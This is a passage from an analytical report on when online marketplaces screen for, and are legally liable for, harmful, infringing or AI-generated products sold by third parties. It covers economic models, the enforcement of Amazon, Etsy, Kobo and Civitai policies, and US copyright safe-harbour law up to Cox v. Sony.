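Jeon and colleagues then add a liability rule. The marketplace escapes liability if it does a required minimum of screening and removes every infringing copy it identifies. They look at cases where the minimum is higher than the marketplace would choose on its own and the marketplace finds compliance worthwhile.

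Innovators then earn more per buyer but may have fewer buyers. Suppose that slightly stricter screening raises an innovator's earnings per buyer by 2% and lowers what buyers gain from each product by 4%. Innovation rises if a 1% fall in the marketplace's value to buyers drives away less than 0.5% of them, and falls if it drives away more. When innovation falls, everyone in the model is worse off, including the innovators the rule was meant to protect.

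Stricter screening can also lead the marketplace to change its commission. A higher rate brings in more from each sale but discourages sellers and buyers. The marketplace can raise the rate if screening makes them less sensitive to it, but does better to lower it if they become more sensitive. An author protected from copies could therefore lose some of the benefit to the marketplace through a higher commission.

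### Side effects of liability

In Hua and Spier's model, sellers are harmful or safe by nature, so a platform can only make buying safer by keeping the harmful ones out. Real sellers can also choose how careful to be, and *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models this choice as how much they spend on safety. In that model, a platform that has to compensate victims raises its commission to recover the money. Sellers then raise their prices and spend less on safety, which can leave buyers worse off.

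In *消費者政策に関する関心事*, a Japanese presentation on consumer policy, Zennyo (2025) explains that this side effect is larger when the platform has more market power, because it raises its commission more, and when sellers are irresponsible, because the compensation bill grows faster. Zennyo also warns against rules that apply only to the biggest platforms, because they could make buying there safer and so draw business away from smaller rivals.

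In Zennyo's model, liability can leave buyers better or worse off overall. It does more good if the platform can screen out judgment-proof sellers, because the platform then invests more in screening. The platform in the model would not accept any liability voluntarily. According to Yasui, Amazon announced in August 2021 that it would itself pay claims of up to $1,000. But an appeal court had already ruled against Amazon in the battery case, so the announcement is weak evidence that platforms accept liability voluntarily.

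Yasui's own objection is that safety may get worse if buyers know that the platform will compensate them. Buyers then worry less about doubtful products, and careful sellers can no longer charge much more than careless ones. A seller with no reviews to protect, or whose buyers do not care about safety, has little reason to spend money on it.

This argument is much weaker for bystander harm. Buyers who never cared about an imitated author will not become more careless because Amazon compensates her. The argument is also weaker for a seller who publishes under disposable names, since he has no reputation that liability could weaken. Zennyo's objection still applies in both cases, because the platform has to recover its costs whoever receives the compensation.

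Full liability can also cause too much screening. In the earlier example, a harmful sale earns the seller and the platform a total of $4 and causes $8 of expected harm, so society loses $4. A platform that must pay the full $400 per harm loses $5, because it expects to pay $8 and keeps only its $3 fee. It screens too much because it ignores the $1 that the harmful seller earns. In Hua and Spier's first model, the best level of liability would be $350, at which the platform also loses $4. A lawmaker who sees no value in a fraudster's profit could reasonably keep liability at $400.

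In practice, screening may also block safe products. Suppose the platform pays $200 per harm, so that blocking all 50,000 harmful sales saves it $50,000. If its screening also blocks 2% of the 950,000 safe sales, it loses $57,000 in fees and is better off not screening. Hua and Spier conclude that a platform that makes such mistakes needs more liability, because it does not consider how screening benefits its users.

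That conclusion is hard to accept when the sellers are authors. In the main version of the model, the fee takes a safe seller's entire profit whenever sellers are close to judgment-proof, so she loses nothing if she is blocked. But a novelist whose book Amazon removes by mistake may lose months of income. The more a marketplace has to pay for missing a harmful book, the more wrongful removals it will accept, and the removed authors bear most of the loss. Insurance Journal raised a similar worry in 2019, that liability might lead Amazon to screen sellers too strictly.

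The effects also depend on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a marketplace pays for the harm however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it did too little to prevent it. Jeon and colleagues find that negligence tends to work better when innovators can rarely prove that a particular copy infringed and harmed them, and when buyers gain little from copies. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that negligence attracts more consumers than strict liability if the platform charges consumers and the victims are bystanders.

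A third approach makes liability depend on what the marketplace knew, which can discourage it from checking its listings. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, describe the EU's safe-harbour rules as creating "perverse incentives" for platforms not to monitor what happens on them.

### What generative AI changes

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where each creator can make an item by hand, at a cost, or generate one for free. Generated items are as good as handmade ones, and the platform cannot tell them apart, but the generator produces some types of content much more often than others. As a result, popular subjects become crowded and niches are left unfilled, so people find less that they like.

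Suppose half of the audience wants romance and half wants military history, and a generator produces nine romances for every history. If every creator uses it, the platform earns 11% less than it would from an even supply, under one version of the model's formula. A platform would therefore have its own reason to limit generation. Since it cannot detect generated items, Chaimanowong proposes that it pay extra for content in short supply, which makes manual work worthwhile again. The model covers likes on a content platform rather than sales in a shop. Its platform also loses money only through poor variety, so it has no added reason to protect a bystander.

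The effect of generation on harmful goods is mostly inferred from the older models. Cheap generation probably increases the number of harmful sellers. A larger λ makes more screening worthwhile only if the marketplace already has a reason to screen.

Low sales per title may matter more. A marketplace has to check each title once, but it saves money only on the harmful copies it would have sold. In the example with $200 liability, it loses $1 on each harmful sale. If 5% of new titles are harmful and a typical title sells three copies, checking one title saves an average of 15 cents. That could pay for an automated check, but not for a person to read the book.

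An upfront charge could deter harmful sellers before anyone checks their products. Hua and Spier show how a non-refundable application fee could replace the fee per sale. Suppose the application fee is $3. A safe seller who earns $3 is willing to pay it. A harmful seller earns $4 if not caught, but if the platform catches 30% of harmful sellers, that seller expects only 70% of $4, or $2.80, and stays away. Etsy's 20-cent listing fee is a deterrent of the same kind, but a tiny one. Amazon charges sellers nothing upfront to publish a paperback. A larger fee might also put off honest first-time authors who do not know whether their book will sell.

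A fee of this kind would also help with sellers who return under new names, since they would have to pay it each time. Removal alone may do little to stop them. *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods* cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation that found 157 products on Amazon that Amazon said it had banned. Within two weeks of the first removals or changes, at least 130 items with the same violations had reappeared, some from the same sellers. Those were ordinary goods, and a generator makes it cheaper to replace a removed book or design with a new one.

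Jeon and colleagues extend their model to let copycats return. Each time the marketplace removes an infringing copy, another arrives in the next period, and a copy that gets through stays for good. Suppose nearly all copies infringe and the marketplace catches 80% of them. Without returns, an innovator has an 80% chance of being free of copies. With returns, and with each period counting for 10% less than the one before, the equivalent figure is about 29%. Their main results still hold, but a given level of screening protects the innovator much less. The model also leaves out the cost of checking each new arrival, which would further weaken the marketplace's incentive to screen.

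When generated content is harder to detect, screening costs more and produces more mistakes. Chaimanowong reports that detectors often do badly on output from unfamiliar generators and on content that has been scaled or rotated. Pangram's good results on books suggest that text is currently easier to detect. But even a detector that perfectly identified generated books would not show whether a mushroom is edible or whether a biography copies someone's work. Chaimanowong also cites a model by Chen, Ke and Shin in which the most accurate detector is not always the most profitable one for the platform.

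### Marketplaces that sell the generator

A marketplace may also supply the generator that sellers use to make their products. Neither Hua and Spier nor Jeon and colleagues model this, but Hua and Spier's threshold suggests that it creates a conflict of interest. If the marketplace charges $1 per item sold for the use of its generator, in addition to its $3 fee, it earns $4 from a harmful sale. At a 2% risk of harm, screening is then profitable only if liability exceeds $200 per harm, compared with $150 for a marketplace without a generator.

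When a marketplace charges sellers a monthly subscription, its conflict of interest is mainly over banning them, because a ban ends the seller's payments while removing one shirt does not reduce them. The marketplace therefore has a reason to remove individual items and let the seller stay, which is a poor remedy against someone who can generate a replacement in a minute.

Supplying the tool also makes some screening easier, because the marketplace can record what its generator produced instead of guessing from the finished file. It can also refuse a request for a protected character before there is anything to sell. Charging for the tool may reduce the number of low-quality products. Chaimanowong summarises a model by Yuan and colleagues in which a platform should charge for generation, because otherwise low-quality creators adopt it in large numbers and drive better ones away. A marketplace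 that gives its generator away to attract sellers would lose this benefit.

The image marketplace Shutterstock earns money by licensing its collection to AI developers as training data. Training on generated images can make new models worse, so a marketplace that sells training data has a reason to identify these images and exclude them from what it licenses. It could still sell them to other customers.

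## What rules do marketplaces set for themselves, and do they apply them?

If Hua and Spier's model is right, marketplaces should act fastest against products that buyers regret buying, and slowest against products that satisfy buyers but hurt someone else. Amazon and Etsy have written rules against both kinds, so the rules they enforce are a better test of the model than the rules they write, though the evidence on enforcement is patchy.

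### Amazon's disclosure rule

Since 6 September 2023, Amazon has required sellers to declare AI-generated content, but not AI-assisted content, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. The rule applies when sellers publish a new book or republish an edited one, so they don't have to declare an AI-generated book that they published before that date and haven't edited and republished since.

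According to Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, a guide for authors, Amazon keeps a seller's answer about AI use in its internal records and does not show it on the book's page. The rule therefore doesn't help readers who want to avoid generated books. Keeping the answer private does give sellers less reason to lie, because they may expect a public label to put readers off.

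Outsiders also can't measure how many sellers comply with Amazon's rule on disclosing AI text to the company. None of the ebooks that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled told buyers about AI text, though Pangram, an AI-text detector, found some in more than a third of them. The sample doesn't show how many of those sellers disclosed it to Amazon.

Several companies that cater to authors say Amazon began seriously enforcing its AI disclosure rule in April 2026. Writeo's *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now* describes Amazon removing undisclosed books without warning and suspending repeat offenders. ScribeCount describes "enforcement sweeps" that use AI detectors and include older books. Neither account seems to be based on an Amazon announcement. They are weak evidence because these companies stand to gain when authors worry about compliance, though Amazon could have stepped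 up its checks without saying so.

Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares 94 archived copies of the Content Guidelines, the oldest from 20 September 2023, with the live page in November 2026. The section on AI is the same in all 95 versions. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it too has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

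### The limit on new titles

Amazon did change the number of books a seller can publish in 2026. It had first tightened this limit in September 2023. According to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*, Amazon said then that it had not seen a spike in publishing numbers and wanted to "help protect against abuse". Amazon confirmed to the Authors Guild that the limit was three new titles a day.

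Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports that a limit of ten titles followed in 2025, and that since 21 September 2026 sellers can publish only two titles per format per week. A seller can still publish two books a week, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardcover. Books already on sale are not affected. Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, links the figure to an announcement in Amazon's seller forum. In February 2026, Amazon's help page *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?* mentioned a limit without giving a number, and invited sellers with many titles to ask for an exception.

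The new limit would have slowed some of the sellers described earlier. Bill Johns would have needed more than four years to publish his 445 books, and "John Crane Miller" would have needed five weeks to publish the ten biographies he published in one week.

Amazon still allows a seller to publish 104 books a year in each format, far more than most people can write. The romance novelist Coral Hart says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. If she is right, the limit is more than eight times the pace needed to gain that advantage.

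A seller could also get around the limit by opening more accounts. The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amazon has introduced identity checks, which should make this harder. The article contrasts these measures with checking what is in the books, but it slightly overstates the difference, since Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with machine learning, other automation and human reviewers.

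The limit is attractive to Amazon because Amazon can apply it without deciding whether a machine wrote a book or whether the book is any good. Amazon probably loses little commission, since most books with AI text sell few copies. But the limit is the same for everyone. A novelist who brings thirty older books to Amazon needs fifteen weeks to publish them unless Amazon grants an exception, while a seller with a single dangerous foraging guide can publish it at once.

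### Etsy and Kobo

Etsy's rule gives buyers more information because its Creativity Standards, last updated in June 2025, place the AI disclosure in the listing description, where buyers can read it before they pay. However, Etsy puts generated designs under the heading "Designed by a seller", together with hand-drawn designs, so buyers cannot distinguish them by the heading alone. Etsy also asks that every item have "a human touch", but an original prompt is enough.

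Etsy relies on information from sellers to assign its headings. A spokesperson confirmed this when the company introduced them in July 2024, while trying to crack down on mass-manufactured goods, according to Modern Retail's *Sellers are cautiously optimistic about Etsy’s new labeling policy* (2024). Etsy's *Our House Rules* also require sellers to describe accurately how an item was made and by whom. A seller who hides the use of AI breaks both rules. But sellers have more reason to hide it on Etsy than on Amazon, because they may lose the sale on Etsy if they disclose it.

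Other marketplaces have gone further. The stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied required artists to label generated images and banned generated images of real brands. Holloway reports that the ebook store Kobo rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload, though that figure covers all rejected titles, not just generated ones. Kobo's head, Michael Tamblyn, called the approach "writer first" rather than "reader first". He cited the threat authors see in AI and the time his staff can give human authors if they reject more books.

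Kobo is the clearest case of a marketplace that claims to reject products for the sake of someone other than the buyer. The policy may also be good business, because a smaller store has to attract authors who could easily publish only with Amazon, and it loses little by refusing books that hardly anyone would buy.

### Civitai's ban on requests for real people

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied Civitai, a marketplace where fulfilling a customer's request can seriously harm someone else. The site hosts AI-generated images and the models that produce them, and had about 3 million registered users in late 2024. Users can post "bounties", which are requests with a reward in a virtual currency worth a tenth of a cent per unit, and other users compete to fulfil them. The researchers collected 4,847 requests from October 2023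 to January 2025. About 30% were for finished images, and most of the rest were for reusable add-ons to image generators, which are tools rather than generated products.

Adult content made up 48% of the requests. Its weekly share grew over the period and passed half by September 2024. Civitai's adult ratings cover graphic violence as well as nudity and sex, so the share of sexual requests is somewhat lower. The 48% figure also depends on how strictly one rates the example images. When the researchers ran OpenAI's moderation software on the same images, its results matched Civitai's ratings for only 77% of the requests, and it flagged fewer requests.

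Requests for images of real people were much rarer. The researchers found 323, about 7% of the total, and 24 of these were explicit. Women were the subject of 289, most often actresses. In four cases, the requester claimed to be asking for pictures of himself or his spouse. One of them said the woman was his wife only after other users had questioned the request. Civitai gave the woman no way to confirm that she had agreed.

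Civitai had rules to protect the people depicted. It showed a notice on some of these requests saying that only non-sexual, non-commercial images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones. There were too few explicit requests for the exact percentage to mean much, but the notice was missing from ten of the requests where it mattered most.

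In August 2024, Civitai banned requests for real people altogether. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests, including explicit ones, were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They collected only requests that were still public, so they could not count those Civitai had already deleted. They also don't compare the number of new requests before and after the ban, so they can't rule out that it deterred some people. In May 2025, after the period their data cover, Civitai extended its stricter policy to the whole site.

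Software picked out 346 suspected requests for likenesses of real people, and one researcher reviewed all of them by hand. Civitai had the resources to do the same, so the cost of checking is not a convincing excuse.

Adult requests paid out about $13,800 in total and the others about $13,500, although some users also paid each other outside the system. A commission on these sums would be trivial for a site with over 12 million monthly visitors, so direct income from the requests does not explain the neglect either. Civitai may have been more worried about driving away users who came for adult content, or it may have given the problem little attention.

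### Seeds for flowers that do not exist

Marketplaces can be slow to act even when the buyer is the victim. Maiberg (2026), in *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist*, found sellers on eBay, Amazon and Etsy advertising seeds with pictures of rainbow-coloured roses and plants that bloom as butterflies. One eBay seller made 37,271 sales of seeds for imaginary roses before eBay banned the account. Only the listing picture is generated, so this is false advertising rather than the sale of a generated product.

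The scam existed before AI image generators were widely available, but it has become more common because they make the pictures so easy to produce. A moderator of a Reddit forum on mushrooms told Maiberg in 2024 that some listings had stayed up unchanged for years, and that the seller only had to pay for postage and a bag and spend a few hours collecting random seeds.

Malwarebytes' *Scammers are using AI to sell impossible flowers* (2026) found a packet of cat-faced flower seeds on sale for about $5.75. At that price, the rose seller would have taken in around $214,000. Few people will spend an hour pursuing a refund of $5.75. Buyers also have to wait for the seeds to grow before they learn the truth, and Malwarebytes points out that the seller can be gone before the first shoots appear.

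Reviews gave some warning, but it was not always clear. At one Etsy shop that Maiberg examined, some customers praised healthy-looking seeds, while others had received the wrong plant or nothing.

People can find these listings without an AI detector. Etsy classes plants and other natural items as "handpicked" and requires their sellers to show pictures of the real, final product. Maiberg found a giant purple sunflower on sale there, which plainly breaks that rule. Maiberg also found many such pictures on eBay and Amazon by searching for "sunflower teddy bear seeds", and marketplaces that want to catch these sellers could start with the same search.

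### Honest sellers removed by mistake

Stricter enforcement would catch more of these sellers, but it would also penalize more honest ones. Some authors already say that Amazon has punished them for nothing. In *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (2026), the podcast host Thomas Umstattd says that more authors than ever are losing their KDP accounts, and that many of them did nothing wrong. When Amazon closes an account, it removes all of the author's books from the store and may withhold royalties it already owes. Umstattd blames automated systems that misread a book's details, as well as rivals who send fake page reads to an author's books to make Amazon suspect fraud.

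His guest, Lesley Hensell, co-founded a consulting firm that helps suspended sellers. She says an author can lose her account when someone publishes a copied version of her book, builds up some sales and then reports the original as the infringing one. Amazon may accept this claim, Hensell says, because the copy has a sales history. She and Umstattd advise authors to register their copyright to have dated proof.

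A similar complaint predates Amazon's AI rule. Publishers Weekly's *Protecting Your Work* (2023) describes an author whose book had been on sale for years when Amazon accused it of infringing someone's rights and threatened to suspend the author's whole account. The author owned the copyright, but Amazon did not respond to requests for an explanation. According to its Content Guidelines, Amazon tells sellers when it removes a title and lets them appeal.

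These accounts make it likely that wrongful terminations happen, but they don't show how often. Hensell earns her living from suspended sellers, the Publishers Weekly story comes from a friend of the author, and neither source gives a count. Most of the mistakes they describe concern copyright and fraud, not AI detection.

Automated checks for AI text would also make errors. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures suggest that sellers released about 300,000 ebooks a month in late 2025, roughly 60% of them with AI text. The table shows how many books a check would flag each month if it caught every real case and wrongly flagged either 1% of other books or 0.04%, the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues cite for Pangram. The share of copied books is an illustrative assumption.

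| What the check looks for | Share of new ebooks | Correct flags | Wrong flags at 1% | Wrong flags at 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 60% | 180,000 | 1,200 | 48 |
| Text copied from another book | 0.1% | 300 | 2,997 | 120 |

At the 1% error rate, fewer than one in a hundred flags for AI text would be wrong, because AI text is so common. But a check for copying with the same error rate would flag about ten innocent sellers for every guilty one. The rarer a problem is, the more accurate an automated check has to be before a marketplace can fairly act on its results without human review. Most harms that matter to bystanders are rare. In the Civitai study, software flagged 31 explicit requests as possibly targeting real people, and the human reviewer rejected seven of those flags.

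When marketplaces penalize whole accounts, wrong flags do more harm to authors with many books. If each book has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, an author with twenty books has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag. If the chance per book is 0.04%, that author's overall chance is below 1%.

Amazon's disclosure rule depends on how the author worked, so even a perfect detector could not apply it. Authors need not disclose that a tool polished their own draft, even though the result may look generated, but they must disclose a machine draft that they have rewritten heavily, even though it may look human. Of the ebooks that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled, 17% contained some AI text but no more than a quarter of each book, and many of those books' authors could plausibly claim to be exempt. If Amazon suspended accounts on a detector's evidence alone, it would punish some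 people who had followed its rule.

A marketplace can reduce this risk by also looking for other evidence. In *What you see is (not) what you get*, Science Feedback investigated clothing sellers on the resale site Vinted whose listing pictures a detector had flagged as probably machine-generated. It advises readers not to rely on such tools alone, and it found more evidence in reviews from buyers whose clothes had arrived with the labels removed. Such checks take a person's time, which is hard to justify commercially for a book that sells few copies.

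### Whose losses do marketplaces act on?

Amazon's written rules protect third parties as well as buyers. They ban books that violate copyright, trademark, privacy or publicity rights (control over the commercial use of a person's name or image). They also ban some books that harm only the buyer, such as those Amazon considers "typically disappointing to customers". Amazon also refuses plain copies of out-of-copyright books if its store already has a free version. Those copies infringe nobody's rights, so the rule mainly keeps customers from paying for something they could get for free.

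Amazon protects authors less consistently. Outside the United States, it bans summaries and study guides based on copyrighted books unless the copyright holder has agreed in writing. It has no such ban in the United States, so an American author may find a machine-generated summary for sale beside her own book. The difference probably reflects Amazon's view of its legal risk in each place, since the author's loss is much the same everywhere.

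Hensell's advice to authors suggests that buyers also come first in practice. She tells authors who report a knockoff to say that it is "causing confusion for buyers", because Amazon cares about intellectual property but more about customers who feel cheated. This is one consultant's opinion, but she has handled many disputes with Amazon, and Hua and Spier's model would predict the same.

Marketplaces do not always act when buyers are harmed. Amazon's main response to complaints about a book's quality may be to pass them on to the publisher. In its *Guide to Kindle Content Quality*, Amazon says it will tell publishers about problems that readers report and help them make corrections. This is sensible for typing errors but inadequate for a foraging guide that mislabels a poisonous mushroom, because it relies on the person who made the mistake to recognise it. The seed sellers cheated thousands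 of buyers, and eBay acted only after one seller had made more than 37,000 sales.

The evidence suggests that marketplaces act against what drives buyers away rather than against whatever does harm. Kobo and the stock-image platform are partial exceptions, though the platform's ban on branded images also protects it from copyright claims. The seed case suggests that buyers also have to notice the harm soon and mind enough to complain. Where they don't, marketplaces seem to prefer measures that require no judgment about individual products, such as Amazon's limit on new titles. Such a limit slows down people who publish in bulk, but it doesn't help an author with one convincing imitator or a woman who is the subject of a single request.

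## When is a US marketplace liable for infringing products?

If an author cannot find the seller who copied her book, she will want the marketplace to pay, or at least to remove the copy. Her chances depend mainly on federal copyright law. A brand owner whose name or logo appears on a machine-generated shirt can also use trademark law.

In many cases a marketplace owes nothing for infringing products, but when it is liable, the damages can be large compared with its fees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of economic harm, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Etsy earns $1.50 in listing fee and commission on a $20 print with free shipping, so one $750 award would equal its income from 500 prints. If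 a copied design would sell three prints, earning Etsy $4.50, Etsy gains by removing it once the chance of a $750 award exceeds 0.6%.

A copyright owner can try to hold a marketplace liable on three grounds:

| Ground | What the owner has to show | Does the marketplace have to know? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The marketplace itself copied or distributed the work | No |
| Contributory liability | It intended people to use its service for infringement | Yes, but knowledge alone is not enough |
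| Vicarious liability | It could control the infringement and profited directly from it | No |

The row on contributory liability gives the law since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Before then, lower courts held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

Congress created the copyright safe harbour in 1998 as section 512(c) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It covers material that users store on an online service. A marketplace that meets its conditions owes no damages on any of the three grounds, although a court can still order it to remove an item or close an account. Marketplaces don't have to meet the conditions, and one that doesn't is liable only if the copyright owner proves one of the three grounds.

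### What a marketplace has to do

A marketplace loses the safe harbour for an item if it leaves the item up when it knows that the item infringes or knows of facts that make the infringement obvious ("red flag" knowledge). But it has no duty to search for infringements. As Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, courts require knowledge of specific infringing items, because otherwise a company would have to go looking for them.

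Red flags are hard to prove. Samson's *Corbis Corporation v. Amazon.com, Inc., et al* describes a 2004 case over 230 photographs that outside sellers on Amazon had copied from the picture agency Corbis. Corbis sued without first notifying Amazon, and lost. The court found no red flags in the listings, and gave words such as "pirate" and "bootleg" as examples of what would count. Someone selling a generated picture of a film character has no reason to use such words.

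A company can sometimes have red-flag knowledge about a whole group of works. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York, held that a jury could reasonably find that the music storage service MP3tunes had such knowledge about Beatles songs or was wilfully blind to their infringement. A film studio that had told a marketplace it has never licensed any shirts could try a similar argument against that marketplace.

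Most owners rely on notices instead. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* lists what a notice needs, including a signature, contact details, and enough information to identify the copied work and find the infringing item. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swear that they are authorised to act for the owner.

The ruling in *Hendrickson v. eBay, Inc* (2001) depended on these details. Robert Hendrickson, who owned a documentary about Charles Manson, wrote to eBay that sellers were offering pirated DVDs of it. He refused to give eBay the item numbers or to swear to his claim, and he never explained how eBay could tell pirated copies from the authorised videotapes of the film. The court therefore disregarded his letters, and eBay kept the safe harbour. Judge Kelleher added that item numbers would be unnecessary if a studio told eBay that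 every copy of an unreleased film was illegal, since eBay could search for the title.

A marketplace that receives a proper notice must remove the item "expeditiously". Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Print-on-Demand Vendor Doesn't Qualify for DMCA Safe Harbor* (2020) covers a case against RageOn, which printed users' pictures on goods. RageOn promised to respond within 24 hours but took 18 to 23 days to remove two photographs, and the court held that this was too slow.

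US law has notice and takedown but no general staydown duty, so a marketplace that removes an item does not have to keep copies of it from returning. When Hendrickson sued Amazon over the same film, the court held that his notice did not cover an item that a seller listed nine months later, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2004). The lack of a staydown duty favours sellers who can quickly generate a replacement.

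Section 512 also makes removal the safer choice for a marketplace that has received a notice, because it protects marketplaces that remove items in good faith, even if the items turn out to be lawful. If the seller sends a counter-notice, the marketplace must restore the item after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. An author whose imitator reports her original as the copy could therefore lose at least two weeks of sales. She can sue him for knowingly making a false claim, but he may be hard to find, like other judgment-proof sellers.

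Finally, a marketplace must have a reasonable policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. In the Corbis case, Amazon satisfied this condition by warning sellers that repeated violations could lead to permanent suspension and by removing many sellers, even though its policy never used the words "repeat infringer". The condition is less effective against sellers who use a new name for each batch of books, because no one account builds up a record of infringement.

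### Does a commission cost a marketplace its safe harbour?

A marketplace also loses its protection under Section 512(c) if it both receives "a financial benefit directly attributable to the infringing activity" and has "the right and ability to control" that activity.

A commission looks like a direct benefit, since the marketplace earns it on the infringing sale. Congress did not want ordinary set-up fees and flat monthly charges to count, so a flat listing fee such as Etsy's 20 cents is easier to defend than its 6.5% commission. A marketplace could argue that its commission is not a direct benefit because honest sellers pay it too. According to a 1998 House of Representatives report, quoted in an answer on Law Stack Exchange, there is generally no direct benefit if the infringer makes "the same kind of payment" as other users.

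Courts have given that reply little support. The Copyright Office cites a 2017 ruling, *Venus Fashions v. ContextLogic*, that a commission on sales, including sales of infringing goods, was a direct financial benefit. The court in Hendrickson's case against Amazon had also found a direct benefit. The court in his case against eBay, which charged a percentage of the winning bid, did not decide the question.

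eBay and Amazon won those cases because they lacked control over the infringement. Any marketplace can delete a listing, and the statute requires it to do so after a proper notice. If the power to delete counted as control, a marketplace would lose the safe harbour by having the very power it needs to qualify. The Second Circuit and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, therefore require "something more", such as "substantial influence" over what users do. eBay never held or inspected the videos, and the buyer and seller completed the sale between themselves.

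A marketplace therefore does not lose its safe harbour by taking a commission unless it also has this stronger kind of control. The Copyright Office doubts that Congress intended the extra requirement, but it warns that too broad a rule could "swallow the safe harbors", because most online services operate for profit.

Some ordinary marketplace activities are closer to control. One court described active "selecting, monitoring, or marketing" of users' content as substantial influence. Etsy advertises its sellers' products for a fee, so a rights owner could argue that Etsy markets an infringing shirt as well as hosting the listing.

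Reviewing products before they go on sale may also count as control, which could discourage marketplaces from screening. Judge Kelleher ruled that eBay did not lose its safe harbour by searching for suspicious listings, since Congress did not want to penalise voluntary monitoring. A marketplace that checks listings after they appear is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that reviews each product beforehand.

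### When the marketplace prints the product

Print on demand gives a marketplace more control, because someone has to manufacture the infringing item. The leading case, *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle*, concerned paintings that users uploaded to Zazzle, a site that printed them on mugs and shirts. In 2017, a California court held that the safe harbour covered images on Zazzle's website but not the goods it printed. Zazzle chose which types of goods to offer, set their prices, and made, inspected and shipped them.

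Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *DMCA Safe Harbor Doesn't Protect Zazzle's Printing of Physical Items* (2017) objects that Zazzle's choice of T-shirts had nothing to do with the infringement, which came from the pictures users chose. It argues that a simpler reason to deny protection would have been that making and shipping goods is not an online service. That reason better explains why the safe harbor can cover a picture on a screen but not the same picture on a mug.

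A jury ordered Zazzle to pay $460,000. The trial judge cut this to $351,000 for lack of evidence that the infringement was wilful, but the Ninth Circuit restored the full amount in 2019 (Proskauer, 2019). For two years, Zazzle had kept the same checks despite repeated notice that they were ineffective. It relied on users' promises that they held the rights, although it knew some were false. It also let a user who had offered over 2,000 infringing products stay on the marketplace.

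Another California court reached the opposite result in 2021. Users of the site Pixels had sold goods with Sid Avery's photographs of stars such as Frank Sinatra, and the copyright holder sued Pixels. FKKS, a law firm, explains that the court did not consider Pixels to have made the copies. Users chose the pictures and products and set the final prices, while outside manufacturers did the printing. Pixels processed the payments and passed on the orders, which did not give it enough control to lose the safe harbour.

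Under these rulings, Etsy has a fairly strong position when a separate firm prints the shirt. The printer's position is weaker because it makes the infringing item. Amazon's position may differ between the ebook and paperback of the same book, since it stores and delivers the seller's ebook file but prints the paperback itself, as Zazzle did with its mugs. However, Technology & Marketing Law Blog lists *King v. Amazon*, in which CreateSpace, Amazon's former print service, was not liable for publishing an allegedly infringing book.

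### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications sells internet access. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with warnings and could end with a closed account. In two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

Cox could not use the DMCA's safe harbour because an appeal court had found its repeat-infringer policy inadequate. A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeal court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

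On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox by nine votes to none, as SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. An owner can prove this intent in two ways:

- **Inducement:** the company actively encourages infringement through specific acts. Grokster did this by promoting its file-sharing software as a way to get copyrighted music.
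- **A service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder did not meet this description in a 1984 case, since people could lawfully record a television programme to watch later.

Amazon and Etsy sell huge numbers of lawful goods, so neither service is plausibly tailored to infringement. To induce infringement, a marketplace would have to encourage it, for example by advertising a design tool as a way to put famous film characters on shirts. Leaving an item up after a notice is not enough under Justice Thomas's test.

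Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's test. She would have kept liability for a company that intentionally helps someone else infringe, even without inducement or tailoring. In her view, Cox was not liable because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the password.

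A marketplace usually knows much more than Cox did. It can see the infringing shirt, identify the account that listed it and stop the next sale. Justice Sotomayor's approach might therefore make some marketplaces liable even though it cleared Cox. Ochoa makes a related criticism of the majority, that a service provider can stop serving a customer once it learns of the infringement, whereas the maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer.

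### Is the safe harbour still worth having?

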